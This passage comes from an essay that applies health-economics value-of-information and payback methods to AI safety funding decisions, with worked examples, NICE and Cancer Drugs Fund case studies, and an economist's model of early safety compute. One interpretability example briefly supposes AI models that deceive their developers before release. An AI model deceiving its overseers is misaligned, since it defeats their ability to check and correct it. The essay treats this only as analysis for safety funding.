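Health economists subtract a drug's side effects from its benefits, so their estimate of its net effect on health can be negative. The chain can't give a negative result, because it multiplies four probabilities. But safety research can increase risk, and the most common worry is that it makes AI more capable. *Some Thoughts on Mech Interp* argues that interpretability will speed up capabilities more than safety. Resolution's research could have the same side effect, because a better theory of learning might also make models cheaper to train.

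In the middle case, the mathematicians' grant reduces risk by 0.1 basis points, so a 1% chance that it raises risk by 10 basis points would cancel the whole benefit. The harm also requires fewer steps than the benefit, since developers need no special concern for safety to adopt something that improves their products. But AI companies already spend heavily on capabilities, so they would probably have found most such improvements anyway. A funder should therefore lower its estimate of the harm, just as it lowers its estimate of the benefit for discoveries that would have happened without the grant.

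Research could also do harm by giving decision makers a false sense of safety, according to a commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*. The commenter adds that researchers are biased towards speaking well of their own field and employers.

Even accurate reassurance can raise the risk. Suppose a company will release a system only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. It would hold back a system with a 5% risk, so that system would harm no one. If research lowers the risk to 0.9%, the company releases the system, and the actual risk rises from zero to 0.9%. If a less careful competitor would have released a similar system at 5% anyway, the same research lowers the risk by more than four percentage points. Whether the research raises or lowers the risk therefore depends on how developers behave, which the mathematicians can't control.

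The foundation's filter could also have this effect if it persuades a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. So the foundation should let the payoff range for both proposals extend below zero. It could at least ask the company what it would do without a filter, but to estimate the effect of the mathematicians' work, the foundation would have to guess who will be building AI when the mathematicians finish and how careful those people will be.

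## Value of information and what it is worth to know before choosing

The foundation could be badly wrong about both proposals. It can choose between them using its current guesses, or first pay for a study that would improve those guesses. Health economists use value of information analysis to work out whether such a study is worth its price.

A hypothetical funder has $50 million, which can pay for a safeguard or a research programme but not both. The safeguard is worth 100 units of benefit. The research is worth 800 units if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the funder gives it a 10% chance of success. The research is therefore worth 80 units on average, less than the safeguard. The safeguard costs $0.5 million per unit of benefit, and the funder uses that price to convert between units and dollars.

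### The most that any study could be worth

Imagine that the funder could find out for certain, before choosing, whether the research would succeed. Nine times out of ten the answer would be no, and it would buy the safeguard as planned. One time in ten the answer would be yes, and it would buy the research and get 800 units. The average result is

**0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 800 = 170 units**

compared with 100 if it chooses now. The difference of 70 units, or $35 million, is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). No study of this choice can be worth more, so the funder can turn down a $40 million study without asking how good it is.

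Rothery, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Value of information analytical methods*, give the general formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

**EVPI = E[max U(d, θ)] − max E[U(d, θ)]**

Here *d* is an option, θ stands for all the uncertain numbers, and U(d, θ) is the benefit of option *d* given θ. "Max" means choosing the best option, and E means averaging over all possible values of θ. The two terms differ only in the order of these steps, because perfect information lets the funder learn θ before choosing. The formula assumes that the funder cares only about the average result.

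Health economists who have already simulated a drug's costs and benefits can calculate the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) without running more simulations. They take the net benefit of the best option in each round, average these values, and subtract the average net benefit of the option that is best overall. Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues (2020), in *Value of information analysis for research decisions*, show this with five rounds and three treatments. One treatment has the highest average net benefit, 13 QALYs per patient, but another treatment is better in three of the five rounds. Picking the best treatment in every round would give an average of 15 QALYs, so the EVPI is 2 QALYs per patient.

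Once someone has paid for information, it can help every later patient at no extra cost. In the same example, 100 patients a year face the choice for five years. After discounting, the total EVPI is 943 QALYs, or about $47 million at $50,000 per QALY. A public test of an AI filter could similarly help every company deciding whether to install it, though probably for much less than five years.

### Learning one number at a time

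Most choices depend on several uncertain numbers, and a study usually measures only one or two of them. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the most that learning a particular number could be worth:

**EVPPI = E[max E[U(d, θ) | φ]] − max E[U(d, θ)]**

In this formula, φ is the number the funder would learn, and the vertical bar means "given". To use the formula, an analyst fixes φ at one possible value, averages over all the other uncertain numbers, and notes the value of the best option. The analyst then repeats this for other values of φ and averages the results.

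In the example, the safeguard's 100 units might be the average of two equally likely values, 20 and 180. If the funder learned that the value was 180, it would buy the safeguard. If it learned that the value was 20, it would fund the research instead, which is worth 80. The average of 180 and 80 is 130, which is 30 more than the safeguard's expected 100, so learning the safeguard's value is worth 30 units, or $15 million.

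Learning whether the research will succeed is still worth 70 units. Learning the safeguard's exact value as well leaves the total at 70, not 100, because once the funder knows whether the research will succeed, the safeguard's exact value can't change its choice. The values of separate pieces of information therefore don't generally add up to the value of having them all.

If the safeguard's value were either 85 or 115, learning which would be worth nothing, because the funder would buy it in both cases. Fenwick and colleagues conclude that the most uncertain number isn't necessarily the one to study. For the foundation, the mathematicians' chance of success is far more uncertain than the share of blocked attackers who give up. But studies could narrow the uncertainty about that share, and the results could change which proposal the foundation funds.

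### What a pilot is worth

No real study is perfect. Suppose the funder can buy a $5 million pilot of the research. The pilot gives a positive result 80% of the time if the full programme would succeed and 10% of the time if it would fail. The table shows the probability of each combination.

| | Positive pilot | Negative pilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research would succeed | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Research would fail | 0.09 | 0.81 |

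A positive result has a total probability of 0.17, and it raises the research's chance of success from 10% to 0.08 ÷ 0.17, or 47%. The research is then worth about 376 units and the funder switches to it. A negative result lowers the chance to 2.4%, so the funder keeps the safeguard. The average result with the pilot is

**0.17 × 376 + 0.83 × 100 = 147 units**

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the gain over choosing now, which is 47 units. With X standing for the study's results, the formula is

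**EVSI = E[max E[U(d, θ) | X]] − max E[U(d, θ)]**

The pilot's $5 million could have bought 10 units elsewhere. After those units are subtracted, the expected net benefit of sampling is 37 units, worth $18.5 million. The example assumes that the $5 million is separate from the $50 million.

The pilot is well worth buying even though more than half of its positive results are false, because success is worth so much more than the alternative. In 8 cases out of 100, the pilot correctly leads the funder to switch to the research, which gains 700 units each time. In 9 cases, it wrongly leads the funder to switch, which loses 100 units each time. Averaged over all 100 cases, the gain is 56 units and the loss is 9, which leaves a net gain of 47 units.

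In medicine, analysts repeat the calculation for trials of different sizes and lengths and recommend the design with the highest net benefit. They also count the health lost by patients who receive the worse treatment during the trial. Glynn (2019), in *Practical Methods to Support Research Prioritisation Decisions*, extended the approach to feasibility studies, which check whether a full trial is possible. One such study would report after two years and the main study would take six more, leaving seven of the 15 years Glynn considered to use the answer. The AI funder would also lose benefit while waiting for its pilot, and the 37 units don't include that loss.

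### Claxton and the two separate decisions

Fenwick and colleagues trace these ideas to work by Robert Schlaifer, Howard Raiffa and Ronald Howard between 1959 and 1968, much of it written for business. The health economist Karl Claxton, whose York team later estimated what the NHS gives up when it buys a new drug, adapted the ideas to health care. In *The irrelevance of inference*, Claxton (1999) argued against the medical habit of adopting a treatment only when a statistical test shows that its advantage is unlikely to be due to chance.

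He proposed separating two decisions that such a test combines. The payer should use whichever treatment has the highest expected benefit on present evidence, however uncertain that evidence is, and then ask whether more evidence would be worth its cost. In the AI example, the 10% chance that the safeguard is the wrong choice justifies considering the pilot but not rejecting the safeguard.

This view still conflicts with how many researchers design trials. It implies that a trial too small to give a statistically significant result can be worth running if it improves the decision (Andronis 2015, *Analytic approaches for research priority-setting*). That matters for AI safety, where many useful tests will be small.

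### A heart drug and the option that was missing

In *Priority setting for research in health care*, Philips, Claxton and colleagues (2006) applied the method to a class of drugs that stop blood platelets from clumping, used in patients with unstable angina and some kinds of heart attack. They compared four options: giving the drugs early as part of general treatment, at either of two points around a procedure to open blocked arteries, or not at all.

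Early use of the drug was the best option, costing about £5,700 per QALY gained compared with no drug, far below a threshold of £30,000. Early use could still have been the wrong choice, so the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) was £43 per patient. With about 60,000 new patients a year, and assuming the results stayed useful for ten years, the total EVPI was £20.0 million after discounting.

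The team then calculated how much of this value came from each group of model inputs. Perfect information about how well early use worked was worth £17.7 million. Perfect information about costs, patients' baseline risk or the other ways of using the drugs was worth nothing. A funder should therefore have paid for a trial of early use rather than a study of treatment costs.

Philips and colleagues also added a fifth option, a different anti-clotting drug called clopidogrel. Early use of the original drugs remained the best choice, but there was now a 33% chance that clopidogrel was better value. The EVPI rose from £20 million to £389 million. The original comparison had understated the value of research almost twentyfold because it left out a serious alternative. A funder that compares only a filter and a group of mathematicians could make the same mistake if another option, such as DNA screening,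 might be better than either.

It is harder to say how much the analysis improved on ordinary judgement. NICE's committee had already recommended further research without this calculation, and its recommendations were broadly consistent with the results. But the recommendations didn't include a maximum price for the research or identify which uncertain number mattered most.

### Why a close choice makes information valuable

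If the research's chance of success is *p*, it is worth 800*p* units, and the two options are worth the same when *p* is 0.125. Below that point the funder would buy the safeguard, and the EVPI is 700*p*, the chance of success times the 700 units gained by switching to the research. Above it the funder would buy the research, and the EVPI is 100(1 − *p*), the chance of failure times the 100 units gained by switching to the safeguard.

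| Chance of success | Research worth | Best choice now | EVPI | EVSI of pilot | Pilot's net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 8 | Safeguard | 7 | 0 | −10 |
| 5% | 40 | Safeguard | 35 | 18.5 | 8.5 |
| 10% | 80 | Safeguard | 70 | 47 | 37 |
| 12.5% | 100 | Tie | 87.5 | 61.25 | 51.25 |
| 20% | 160 | Research | 80 | 44 | 34 |
| 50% | 400 | Research | 50 | 0 | −10 |

The EVPI peaks at 87.5 units where the options tie, because that is where a choice made now is most likely to be a serious mistake. Glynn found the same pattern for a treatment to prevent blood clots after a head injury. Research was most valuable at the point where the decision would change from approving the treatment to rejecting it.

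If the research has a 1% chance of success, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is only 7 units, and the pilot is worth nothing because even a positive result would raise the chance to just 7.5%, below the 12.5% needed to change the choice. At 50%, the pilot is also worth nothing, because the research would still be the better choice after a negative result. The pilot covers its cost only if the chance of success is between about 3.5% and 35%.

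### Studies that inform a choice and research that creates an option

The EVPI of $35 million is the value of knowing in advance whether the research programme would succeed, not the value of the programme itself. If success were certain, the research would be worth 800 units, but the EVPI would be zero because there would be nothing left to learn.

In the formulas above, a study changes what the funder knows about θ but not the list of options. The mathematicians would be trying to add an option to that list, a way of training AI that nobody can use today. Much speculative research also aims to create new options, so value of information can't measure its value directly, and a low EVPI is no argument against it.

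In health economics, Andronis similarly describes value-of-information methods as meant for evaluating existing treatments that researchers have already found safe and potentially effective. They aren't designed for choosing among laboratory projects that might lead to new treatments.

HTA has ways to value a product that doesn't exist yet. An analyst can start from what the product would be worth if it worked, which health economists call headroom. For example, a planned drug might add 0.3 QALYs per patient, worth £7,500 at £25,000 per QALY. If the drug would cost £2,500 to make and give, £5,000 is left. For 100,000 patients, that comes to £500 million. If one such drug in ten reaches patients, trying to develop it is worth £50 million, ignoring discounting. A company that expects to spend £80 million should stop unless it can improve one of those numbers.

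Fenwick and colleagues recommend repeating value-of-information analysis during development whenever new evidence or a new competitor appears. If the product doesn't look cost-effective on current evidence, and further research isn't worth its cost, development should stop.

For AI safety, the same reasoning gives

**value of trying = chance of success × (value of new option − value of best existing option) − cost**

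Suppose a successful theory would let developers remove 100 basis points of risk, but by the time it was ready, the best tested safeguards would already remove 60, so success would add 40. At a 1% chance of success, a $20 million attempt would reduce risk by 0.4 basis points on average, at a cost of $50 million per basis point. Progress on near-term safeguards therefore lowers the value of speculative research, unless the research would deal with dangers those safeguards can't.

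The table sorts some of the projects already discussed. The classification is a judgement, and several of them do a little of both.

| Project | Main product | How to value it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing a filter against skilled attackers | Information | EVSI minus cost |
| Placing disguised DNA orders | Information | EVSI minus cost |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report | Information | EVSI minus cost |
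| Resolution's search for a safety guarantee | A new option | Chance of success × gain, minus cost |
| Developing a way to filter training data | A new option | Chance of success × gain, minus cost |
| Interpretability | Both | See the example below |

A method that could show whether a model was deceiving its developers would be a new option for getting information before release. Suppose a company gains 100 units by releasing a sound model and loses 1,000 by releasing a deceptive one, and 5% of its models are deceptive. If it releases every model, it gains an average of 45 units per model. With a perfect detector, it would hold back the deceptive ones and average 95, so the detector is worth 50 units per model. Interpretability research with a 10% chance of producing the detector in time for 20 models would be worth 100 units before subtracting its cost.

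Even if Resolution's programme fails, it could show how hard alignment is. A funder should add the value of that information to the expected value of the programme's success.

AI safety researchers have more often divided their work by subject. A late-2010s interview with the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt in the Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research* separates technical work on making AI systems safe from strategic work on how society should prepare. Strategic work often informs choices and technical work often creates options, but attacking a filter to see whether it breaks is technical work that produces information, and designing a treaty that countries could verify is strategic work that creates an option.

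In the interview's example of how the two kinds of work can be linked, researchers might spend years making neural networks safe, only for advanced AI to use a completely different design. That hasn't happened, since the leading models are still neural networks. But before paying for ten years of theory about one kind of system, a funder might get good value from a small study of whether developers are likely to abandon it.

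### Whose prior, and who will act

These results depend on the prior, the probability the funder starts with. Suppose five experts disagree about this research as widely as they did about the mathematicians' work, with estimates from 0.001% to 5%. The most pessimistic expert would pay at most $3,500 for perfect information, while the most optimistic would pay up to $17.5 million. Only the most optimistic would buy the pilot. The average of the five estimates, 1.2%, gives an EVPI of $4.3 million, which is less than the pilot costs.

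Structured elicitation can produce a prior, but it can't make the experts agree. Using a prior to decide whether to check it is also somewhat circular. A funder that is wrongly sure the research is hopeless will calculate that a pilot is worth nothing, and so will never discover its mistake. Fenwick and colleagues warn against a similar mistake in health models, where analysts sometimes leave out the uncertainty in a number because they have no data on it. They then treat the number as perfectly known, when it may be the one most worth studying. A funder could guard against false certainty by repeating the calculation with the prior of the best-informed person who disagrees with it.

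The pilot's accuracy is another guess. Analysts can simulate plausible results for a clinical trial because they can use statistical theory to estimate the likely error with 450 patients per group. Nobody has a comparable theory for pilots of alignment research, or a record of how often promising early results led to success. If the false positive rate were 30% instead of 10%, the pilot's EVSI would fall from 47 units to 29. At a rate of about 51%, the pilot would no longer be worth its cost. Researchers who judge their own pilots and need a positive result to keep their jobs could plausibly have a rate that high.

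Even accurate information is worthless if nobody acts on it. The standard calculation assumes that everyone will switch to whichever option the new evidence favours. Suppose the funder's board has become attached to the safeguard, so there is only an even chance that the funder would move its $50 million after a positive pilot. The EVSI then halves to 23.5 units. If the chance is below about 21%, the pilot costs more than it is worth.

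Tests that don't change a decision are a bigger problem in AI safety than in a national health service, because the funder that pays for a test often isn't the one that acts on it. A foundation can pay skilled attackers to break a company's filter, but only the company can fix the filter or delay a release. If the company would release the model whatever the test found, the test has no value for that decision, although it might still help a regulator or a customer. Before paying, the foundation could ask the company to say in writing which result would make it delay the release.

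### The payback method on two cancer trials

Prospective payback of research, the main alternative to value of information, deals with this problem directly. An analyst writes down a few possible results of a trial, estimates how doctors would change their prescribing after each one, and calculates the costs and health gains of that change. The analyst then weights these costs and gains by how likely each result seems and subtracts the cost of the trial.

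In *A practical application of value of information and prospective payback of research*, Andronis, Billingham and colleagues (2016) applied both methods to proposals for two British cancer trials. They used only the evidence available when the researchers applied for funding, and valued a QALY at £30,000. The lung cancer trial would compare two platinum drugs, cisplatin and carboplatin, each combined with the same chemotherapy. The prostate cancer trial would test adding one or both of two bone treatments to standard chemotherapy.

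| | Lung cancer trial | Prostate cancer trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of trial | £0.34 million | £2.54 million |
| EVPI | £13.1 million | £8.6 million |
| EVSI | £9.3 million | £3.1 million |
| Net benefit, value of information | £9.0 million | £0.55 million |
| Net benefit, payback | £1.9–2.4 million | £1.5–3.3 million |

Both methods supported both trials, but the lung trial's net benefit was about 16 times the prostate trial's under value of information and roughly equal to it under payback. A funder with a tight budget would still have chosen the lung trial under either method, since it cost much less and returned more per pound.

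The difference is partly due to each method's assumptions about whether doctors will adopt the better treatment. For the lung trial, the value of information analysis assumed that every patient would get the better drug after the trial, while the payback analysis assumed that the drug's share would rise only from 50% to 75%. The trial would cover its cost if that share rose by at least 3.8 percentage points. The prostate trial needed a much larger rise, from 5% of patients to at least 23.5% for each new treatment.

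For the prostate trial, payback gave the higher figure, probably because it counted the correction of poor practice as a benefit of the trial. Existing evidence favoured adding one of the bone treatments, at about £8,100 per QALY, but few patients were receiving it. Philips and colleagues criticise payback for treating research as a way to change what doctors do, when the purpose of research is to find out what they should do. Fenwick and colleagues add that research may not be the cheapest way to change practice, and that analysts can value efforts to improve uptake separately.

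AI safety funders need both value-of-information analysis and payback analysis. Another test like the disguised DNA orders might shame a few suppliers into using checks that already exist, and a payback analysis would count that as a benefit of the test. But if the foundation already knows the checks are worth having, it would probably do better to pay for staff to install them. Where it doesn't know, value-of-information analysis can show whether a test is worth funding, and a payback-style estimate of who will respond can keep the answer realistic.

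Short-lived results are a problem for both methods. Andronis and colleagues assumed that each trial's findings would be published seven years after it started. By value of information, the lung trial would be worthwhile if its findings stayed useful for two months after publication, but the prostate trial's findings would need to stay useful for 20 months. Results from many tests of AI safeguards would not stay useful that long, although the tests are also much quicker to run.

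### How far research funders have used these methods

Health research funders have shown interest in these methods but less commitment to using them. Andronis wrote in 2015 that funders did not formally use either value of information or payback to choose projects. Expert panels still made the decisions by discussion. Five years later, Fenwick and colleagues described real-world use of value of information as limited, despite pilot projects in Britain and the United States.

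The University of York's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions* gives a more favourable account. NICE's 2008 and 2013 methods guides recommended value of information analysis, and a US institute was using its principles to help prioritise $3.8 billion of research. York wrote this account to demonstrate the influence of its own work, but it doesn't contradict Andronis, because an agency can recommend a method or borrow its principles without using the results to decide which studies to fund.

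One obstacle is the time these analyses take. For the two cancer trials, each decision model took about six months to build, and then the payback analysis took two weeks and the value of information analysis took six weeks. Glynn developed faster methods and an online tool, and tested them on past proposals to Britain's main public funder of health research. Funders also have no good way to check whether the predictions are right, because they would have to wait years and then separate the effect of one study from everything else that had changed.

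Those obstacles shouldn't put off an AI safety funder that wants only a rough answer. The $50 million example needs five guesses and a few lines of arithmetic, and the funder has to make three of those guesses anyway to choose between the safeguard and the research. The funder risks stopping halfway, as many health economists do.

*Interpretation of the Expected Value of Perfect Information and Research Recommendations* (Thorn, Coast and Andronis, 2015) reviewed 86 health studies that had calculated an EVPI. Of these, 66 recommended more research and 13 didn't. Only seven also calculated the value of a real, imperfect study, and few gave a figure for the cost of research. Two studies with almost the same EVPI, about £10.7 million, made opposite recommendations. Researchers were more likely than not to recommend further work once the EVPI passed about £1.5 million.

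An EVPI can rule out a study that costs too much, but it can't show that a cheaper study is worth buying. If the AI funder thought its research had a 50% chance of success, perfect information would be worth $25 million. A $5 million pilot would still be a waste of money, because the funder would choose the research whatever the pilot found.

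## Funding now, waiting, or funding in stages

The pilot in the $50 million example cost $5 million and took no time. Real pilots take months or years, and until the results arrive nobody benefits from either option. Health agencies face this problem whenever a company offers them a drug before its trials have finished. Patients want the drug now, but once every hospital uses it, it may be hard for researchers to find out whether it works and for the agency to withdraw it.

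### Four answers to thin evidence

An agency can approve a treatment, reject it, or choose one of two options in between. With "approval with research", the health service pays for the treatment for everyone who might benefit, while a study continues. With "only in research", it pays only for patients in a study.

According to Claxton (2012), approval with research suits a treatment that looks worth its price but needs more evidence. "Only in research" suits one that doesn't look worth its price yet, though a study might show that it is. But an agency may be right to hold back even a treatment that looks like good value.

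Approving a treatment before a further study is done might make the study impossible, because few patients will join a trial that could give them the old treatment if any hospital will give them the new one. Some costs, such as building operating theatres or training surgeons, also can't be recovered. If the study might lead the agency to drop the treatment, it may be better to wait before spending that money, even if the study could run alongside approval.

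*Decision uncertainty and value of further research* applies these questions to a method of repairing a swollen main artery in the abdomen from the inside. If hospitals had already paid for most of the facilities, the irrecoverable costs would be small, but surgical teams would need continuing training, and the operation was irreversible. There were no randomised trials. Perfect information was worth about £11 million across all UK patients, too little to justify a large, long trial. But most of the uncertainty was about how many patients die around the time of the operation, which a short trial or a good observational study could measure. The paper therefore favoured "only in research".

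Koffijberg, Rothery and colleagues (2018) point out in *Value of Information Choices that Influence Estimates* that a treatment may stay in use after a study has shown it to be poor value, because doctors have already adopted it. In England, the health minister Merron (2026) told Parliament in the written answer *Cancer* that if NICE turns down a drug after a trial period of funding, patients already taking it can continue.

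### The Cancer Drugs Fund

England has tried approval with research on a large scale, and the first attempt went badly. In 2010 the government set up the Cancer Drugs Fund to pay for cancer drugs that NICE had turned down or hadn't yet assessed. The Fund had spent £968 million by March 2015, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Cancer Drugs Fund* (2015). The health department knew it needed data on patients' outcomes, but hospitals didn't have to send chemotherapy data to the national dataset until April 2014. Even in 2014–15, only 7% of records included an outcome summary. The National Audit Office concluded that nobody could tell whether the Fund had helped patients live longer.

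The government reformed the Fund in 2016. NICE now puts a drug into it only if more data could settle the doubts about the drug. The company agrees to a discount and a plan for collecting the data, and NICE then appraises the drug again, normally within two years. NHS England's *Cancer Drugs Fund activity update Q4 2023-24* lists 60 of these agreements, of which 37 had ended. NICE recommended permanent funding for 32 of the 37 drugs and refused it for two. For two more, the company didn't supply complete evidence, and the last drug lost its licence. More than 63,000 patients had received drugs under the agreements.

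The evidence often came late. Kang and Cairns (2022) found in *Don't Think Twice, It's All Right* that NICE's two decisions were almost three years apart on average for the first 24 drugs to leave the reformed Fund. For a later group of 24, Afsardeir and Ruiz de Villa found in *Bridging the Uncertainty* that the median time from entering the Fund to getting routine funding was 43.6 months.

Some of the evidence never appeared. In *Does The Reformed Cancer Drug Fund Generate Evidence On Effectiveness?*, Macdonald and Goldacre looked for the protocols of 19 planned studies of NHS patients and found none. Officials told them that staff would write up the methods after collecting the data, which makes it easier to choose an analysis that gives a convenient answer. The second appraisal of one lung cancer drug didn't mention the planned study.

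NICE also made little use of much of the data it received. Kang and Cairns found that nine of the 24 second appraisals did not use the NHS treatment records the Fund had collected. These records often covered too few patients for too short a time. For the drug avelumab, they covered 52 patients with a median follow-up of six months, compared with 116 patients and 16 months in the company's own trial. Longer follow-up of the original trials was more useful, but much of that would probably have happened without the Fund.

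However, the neglected records could have mattered. In *Improving the use of real-world evidence from managed access*, Claire, Adam and colleagues (2025) describe how analysts used NHS records to recalculate cost-effectiveness for 11 drugs. Patients typically died sooner than in the trials. The cost per QALY rose by at least 20% for five drugs, and roughly tripled for one of them. The new figures would probably have influenced five of the 11 decisions. The share is probably lower across the whole Fund, because the analysts mostly picked drugs whose NHS results seemed to differ from the trials.

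NICE's high approval rate could mean that it chose good drugs. Afsardeir and Ruiz de Villa found that companies claimed similar QALY gains before and after the extra data. But Kang and Cairns found that much of the original uncertainty remained and NICE approved most of the drugs anyway. If the new data rarely change a decision, they have little value as information, although patients may still have gained from getting the drugs sooner.

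### Writing the choice into a grant

An AI safety funder can write each of the four answers into a grant.

| Health agency's answer | Grant terms | When they fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve | Full grant | The project looks worth its cost, and no affordable test would change that |
| Approve with research | Full grant with an outside test, a review date and an exit clause | The project looks worth its cost, a test can run alongside it, and stopping would be cheap |
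| Only in research | Pilot grant | The project doesn't look worth its full cost yet, or a full grant would prevent the test or be hard to reverse |
| Reject | No grant | The project doesn't look worth its cost, and no affordable test is likely to change that |

The foundation's filter suits approval with research. The foundation could pay for the filter now, have skilled attackers test it after six months, and stop paying if they got through too often. If every developer switched the filter on at once, though, nobody could compare misuse with and without it. Starting with a few products would keep a comparison group for a while.

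The Cancer Drugs Fund's experience suggests that, before paying out any money, funders should state in the grant who will run the test, when the results are due and what result would end the funding. Milestones, which release money when the grantee reaches an agreed result, work best when an outsider can check it. A funder can check whether the mathematicians have proved a theorem, but if their salaries depend on proving one, they may choose an easy one.

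Resolution's grant from Coefficient Giving is partly staged. Of the money, $108 million is unconditional and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. These conditions concern whether Resolution can use the money, not whether its research is working. Resolution's announcement doesn't mention research milestones or an exit clause, although the grant agreement may include them. On the announced terms, the grant is closer to plain approval than to approval with research.

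Whether a research condition would have helped depends on how much success is worth. Suppose, with invented odds, that the programme has a 10% chance of success and will fail without the second payment of $52 million. Before paying, the funder orders a review as accurate as the pilot in the $50 million example. A favourable review raises the chance of success to 47%, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 2.4%. The payment then makes sense if success is worth more than about twice the payment after a favourable review, or about 42 times the payment ($2.2 billion) after an unfavourable one.

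The review can change the decision only if the value of success lies between those two figures. At Sempere's median price of $27 million per basis point, the upper limit of $2.2 billion buys a reduction of about 80 basis points. A funder who expects success to reduce risk by more than that should make the payment whatever the review finds, so the review would waste money. But for a sceptical funder who gives the programme only a 1% chance of success at the start, the upper limit rises to about $23 billion, or 860 basis points, and there could be good reason to order the review.

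Funding in stages also has drawbacks. Good researchers may not leave secure jobs for a grant that could end in a year. Reviews also take up grantmakers' time, which is already scarce. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient had to close a call for proposals so that its staff could look for projects themselves. *An evaluation of managed access agreements in England based on stakeholder experience* notes similar concerns about the administrative burden of NICE's agreements.

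The research condition may come from other funders later. Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has shown success with research partly automated by AI models. For those funders, Coefficient's $160 million would have paid for a pilot.

### What a delay costs

In the $50 million example, buying the safeguard at once was worth 100 units. Choosing after the pilot was worth 147, before subtracting the 10 units that the pilot's price could have bought elsewhere. If waiting for the result costs a fraction *d* of all the benefits, the pilot is worth buying only while

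**(1 − *d*) × 147 − 10 > 100**

which means that *d* must be below about 25%.

The funder could instead run the safeguard during the pilot, which is approval with research. Suppose it can pay for either option month by month, and the benefits arrive evenly. The safeguard then provides 100*d* units during the pilot, and the total becomes

**100*d* + (1 − *d*) × 147 − 10 = 137 − 47*d***

This is above 100 until *d* reaches about 79%.

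| Benefits lost by waiting | Wait for the pilot | Run the safeguard during the pilot | Buy the safeguard, no pilot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 137 | 137 | 100 |
| 10% | 122 | 132 | 100 |
| 25% | 100 | 125 | 100 |
| 50% | 64 | 114 | 100 |
| 79% | 21 | 100 | 100 |

Irrecoverable costs reduce this advantage. If $15 million of the safeguard's price goes to setup, a funder that later switches to the research can lose money worth up to 30 units. The chance of switching is 17%, so the average loss is about 5 units. Even so, waiting is better only if *d* is below about 5%.

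### How much time is left

The value of *d* depends on how long the pilot takes and how much time the funder has to benefit from the result. If neither option helps once transformative AI arrives, a one-year pilot loses a tenth of the safeguard's benefit when that arrival is ten years away, and half when it is two years away.

Delaying research can also mean that it finishes too late. The table assumes that the research takes three years, the pilot takes one, and the funder runs nothing else during the pilot. It also assumes that transformative AI is equally likely to arrive at any time within the period shown. The units are the same as before.

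| Arrival within | Research in time if it starts now | Research in time after the pilot | Research benefit lost | Safeguard benefit lost | Value with pilot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 40% | 20% | 50% | 36% | 75 |
| 10 years | 70% | 60% | 14% | 19% | 112 |
| 20 years | 85% | 80% | 6% | 10% | 125 |

Buying the safeguard now is worth 100, so waiting for the pilot makes sense in the ten-year and twenty-year cases but not in the five-year case.

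Resolution believes that superintelligence could arrive in the next few years. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites forecasts by Lifland and colleagues of a median of 9 to 18 months between AI that automates coding and AI that outperforms the best human experts. A review that took as long as the Cancer Drugs Fund's would finish well after that period ends.

AI may also be shortening the time left before transformative AI arrives. In its November review of Anthropic's risk report, METR thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold for speeding up AI research. If progress everywhere doubled in speed, a funder who had expected transformative AI within ten years should expect it within five.

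But AI could speed up safety research too. If the pilot took six months instead of a year and the research took 18 months instead of three years, the five-year case would give the same 112 units as the ten-year case does now. The delay becomes more harmful only if AI speeds up capabilities more than safety. That could easily happen, because much alignment research is hard to specify precisely and therefore harder to hand over to AI. *Resolution*, however, argues that models can now make real progress on theoretical problems, where researchers have more ways to check an answer than when they try to raise test scores.

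### Saving until research is cheaper

If AI will soon do much of the research, a funder might do better to save its money. At a 7% return, $20 million grows to about $23 million in two years. If AI halves the cost of research by then, the money will buy about 2.3 times as much research as it would today. The funder will also know more about what advanced AI looks like and which approaches are promising.

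But some research is limited by time rather than money. Suppose again that transformative AI is equally likely to arrive at any point in the next five years. A three-year project that starts now has a 40% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives. If it starts in two years, it has no chance, however cheap it has become.

Saving is better than spending now if AI makes the research faster as well as cheaper. If the work then takes only 18 months, starting in two years gives it a 30% chance of finishing in time. The funder gets 2.3 times as much research, with three quarters of the chance of finishing in time that it would have if funded now. If the chance of success rises in proportion to the amount of research, saving is about 1.7 times as good as spending now.

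That case probably favours saving too much. Much of the new philanthropic money is in AI company shares, which could lose most of their value before the funder spends the money. If many funders wait for the same moment, they will compete for the same researchers and computing, and the price may not fall by half. AI also can't yet replace a team that knows which problems matter, and such a team takes time to build. A funder could spend now on building these teams and stating the problems precisely, while saving money for work that AI may soon do cheaply.

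### Gan's model of early and late spending

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a similar choice about computing power. In his model, an AI company goes from automated coding to AI that outperforms the best experts in 18 months. It uses 50% of its computing to make models more capable, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety research. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which lowers the risk of losing control of AI:

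**monthly risk = (risk from using current models + risk from training stronger ones) × e^(−*S*)**

Adding 0.69 to *S* halves all the risk still to come.

Gan starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe without extra safety work, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then moves computing from customers to safety research, so customers receive 11.5% less service over the 18 months. If the company spreads the extra safety work evenly, the risk falls to 57.7%. If it does more of the work early, starting with more than a third of its computing on safety and later dropping back to 5%, the risk falls to 51%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from doing more safety research, and doing it early lowers the risk by a further 6.7 percentage points. If the risk starts at 25% instead, the early schedule lowers it to about 14%.

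Early work helps because knowledge gained in the first month reduces the risk in every later month. It also takes less service away from customers. The company's computing doubles every six months and its models keep improving, so a given share of computing provides far less service at the start than at the end. Gan finds that a later shift towards safety could be better only if safety research became more than 5.5% more productive each month, nearly doubling every year. The argument for saving depends on a similar rise in productivity, which rapid automation might provide.

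Gan's percentages aren't evidence that safety research works, because he set the research's productivity to match a judgement that a one-year pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. He also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months, and that safety knowledge depends on the share of computing used for safety research rather than the amount. If knowledge also grew with the amount of computing, one of the reasons for spending early would disappear.

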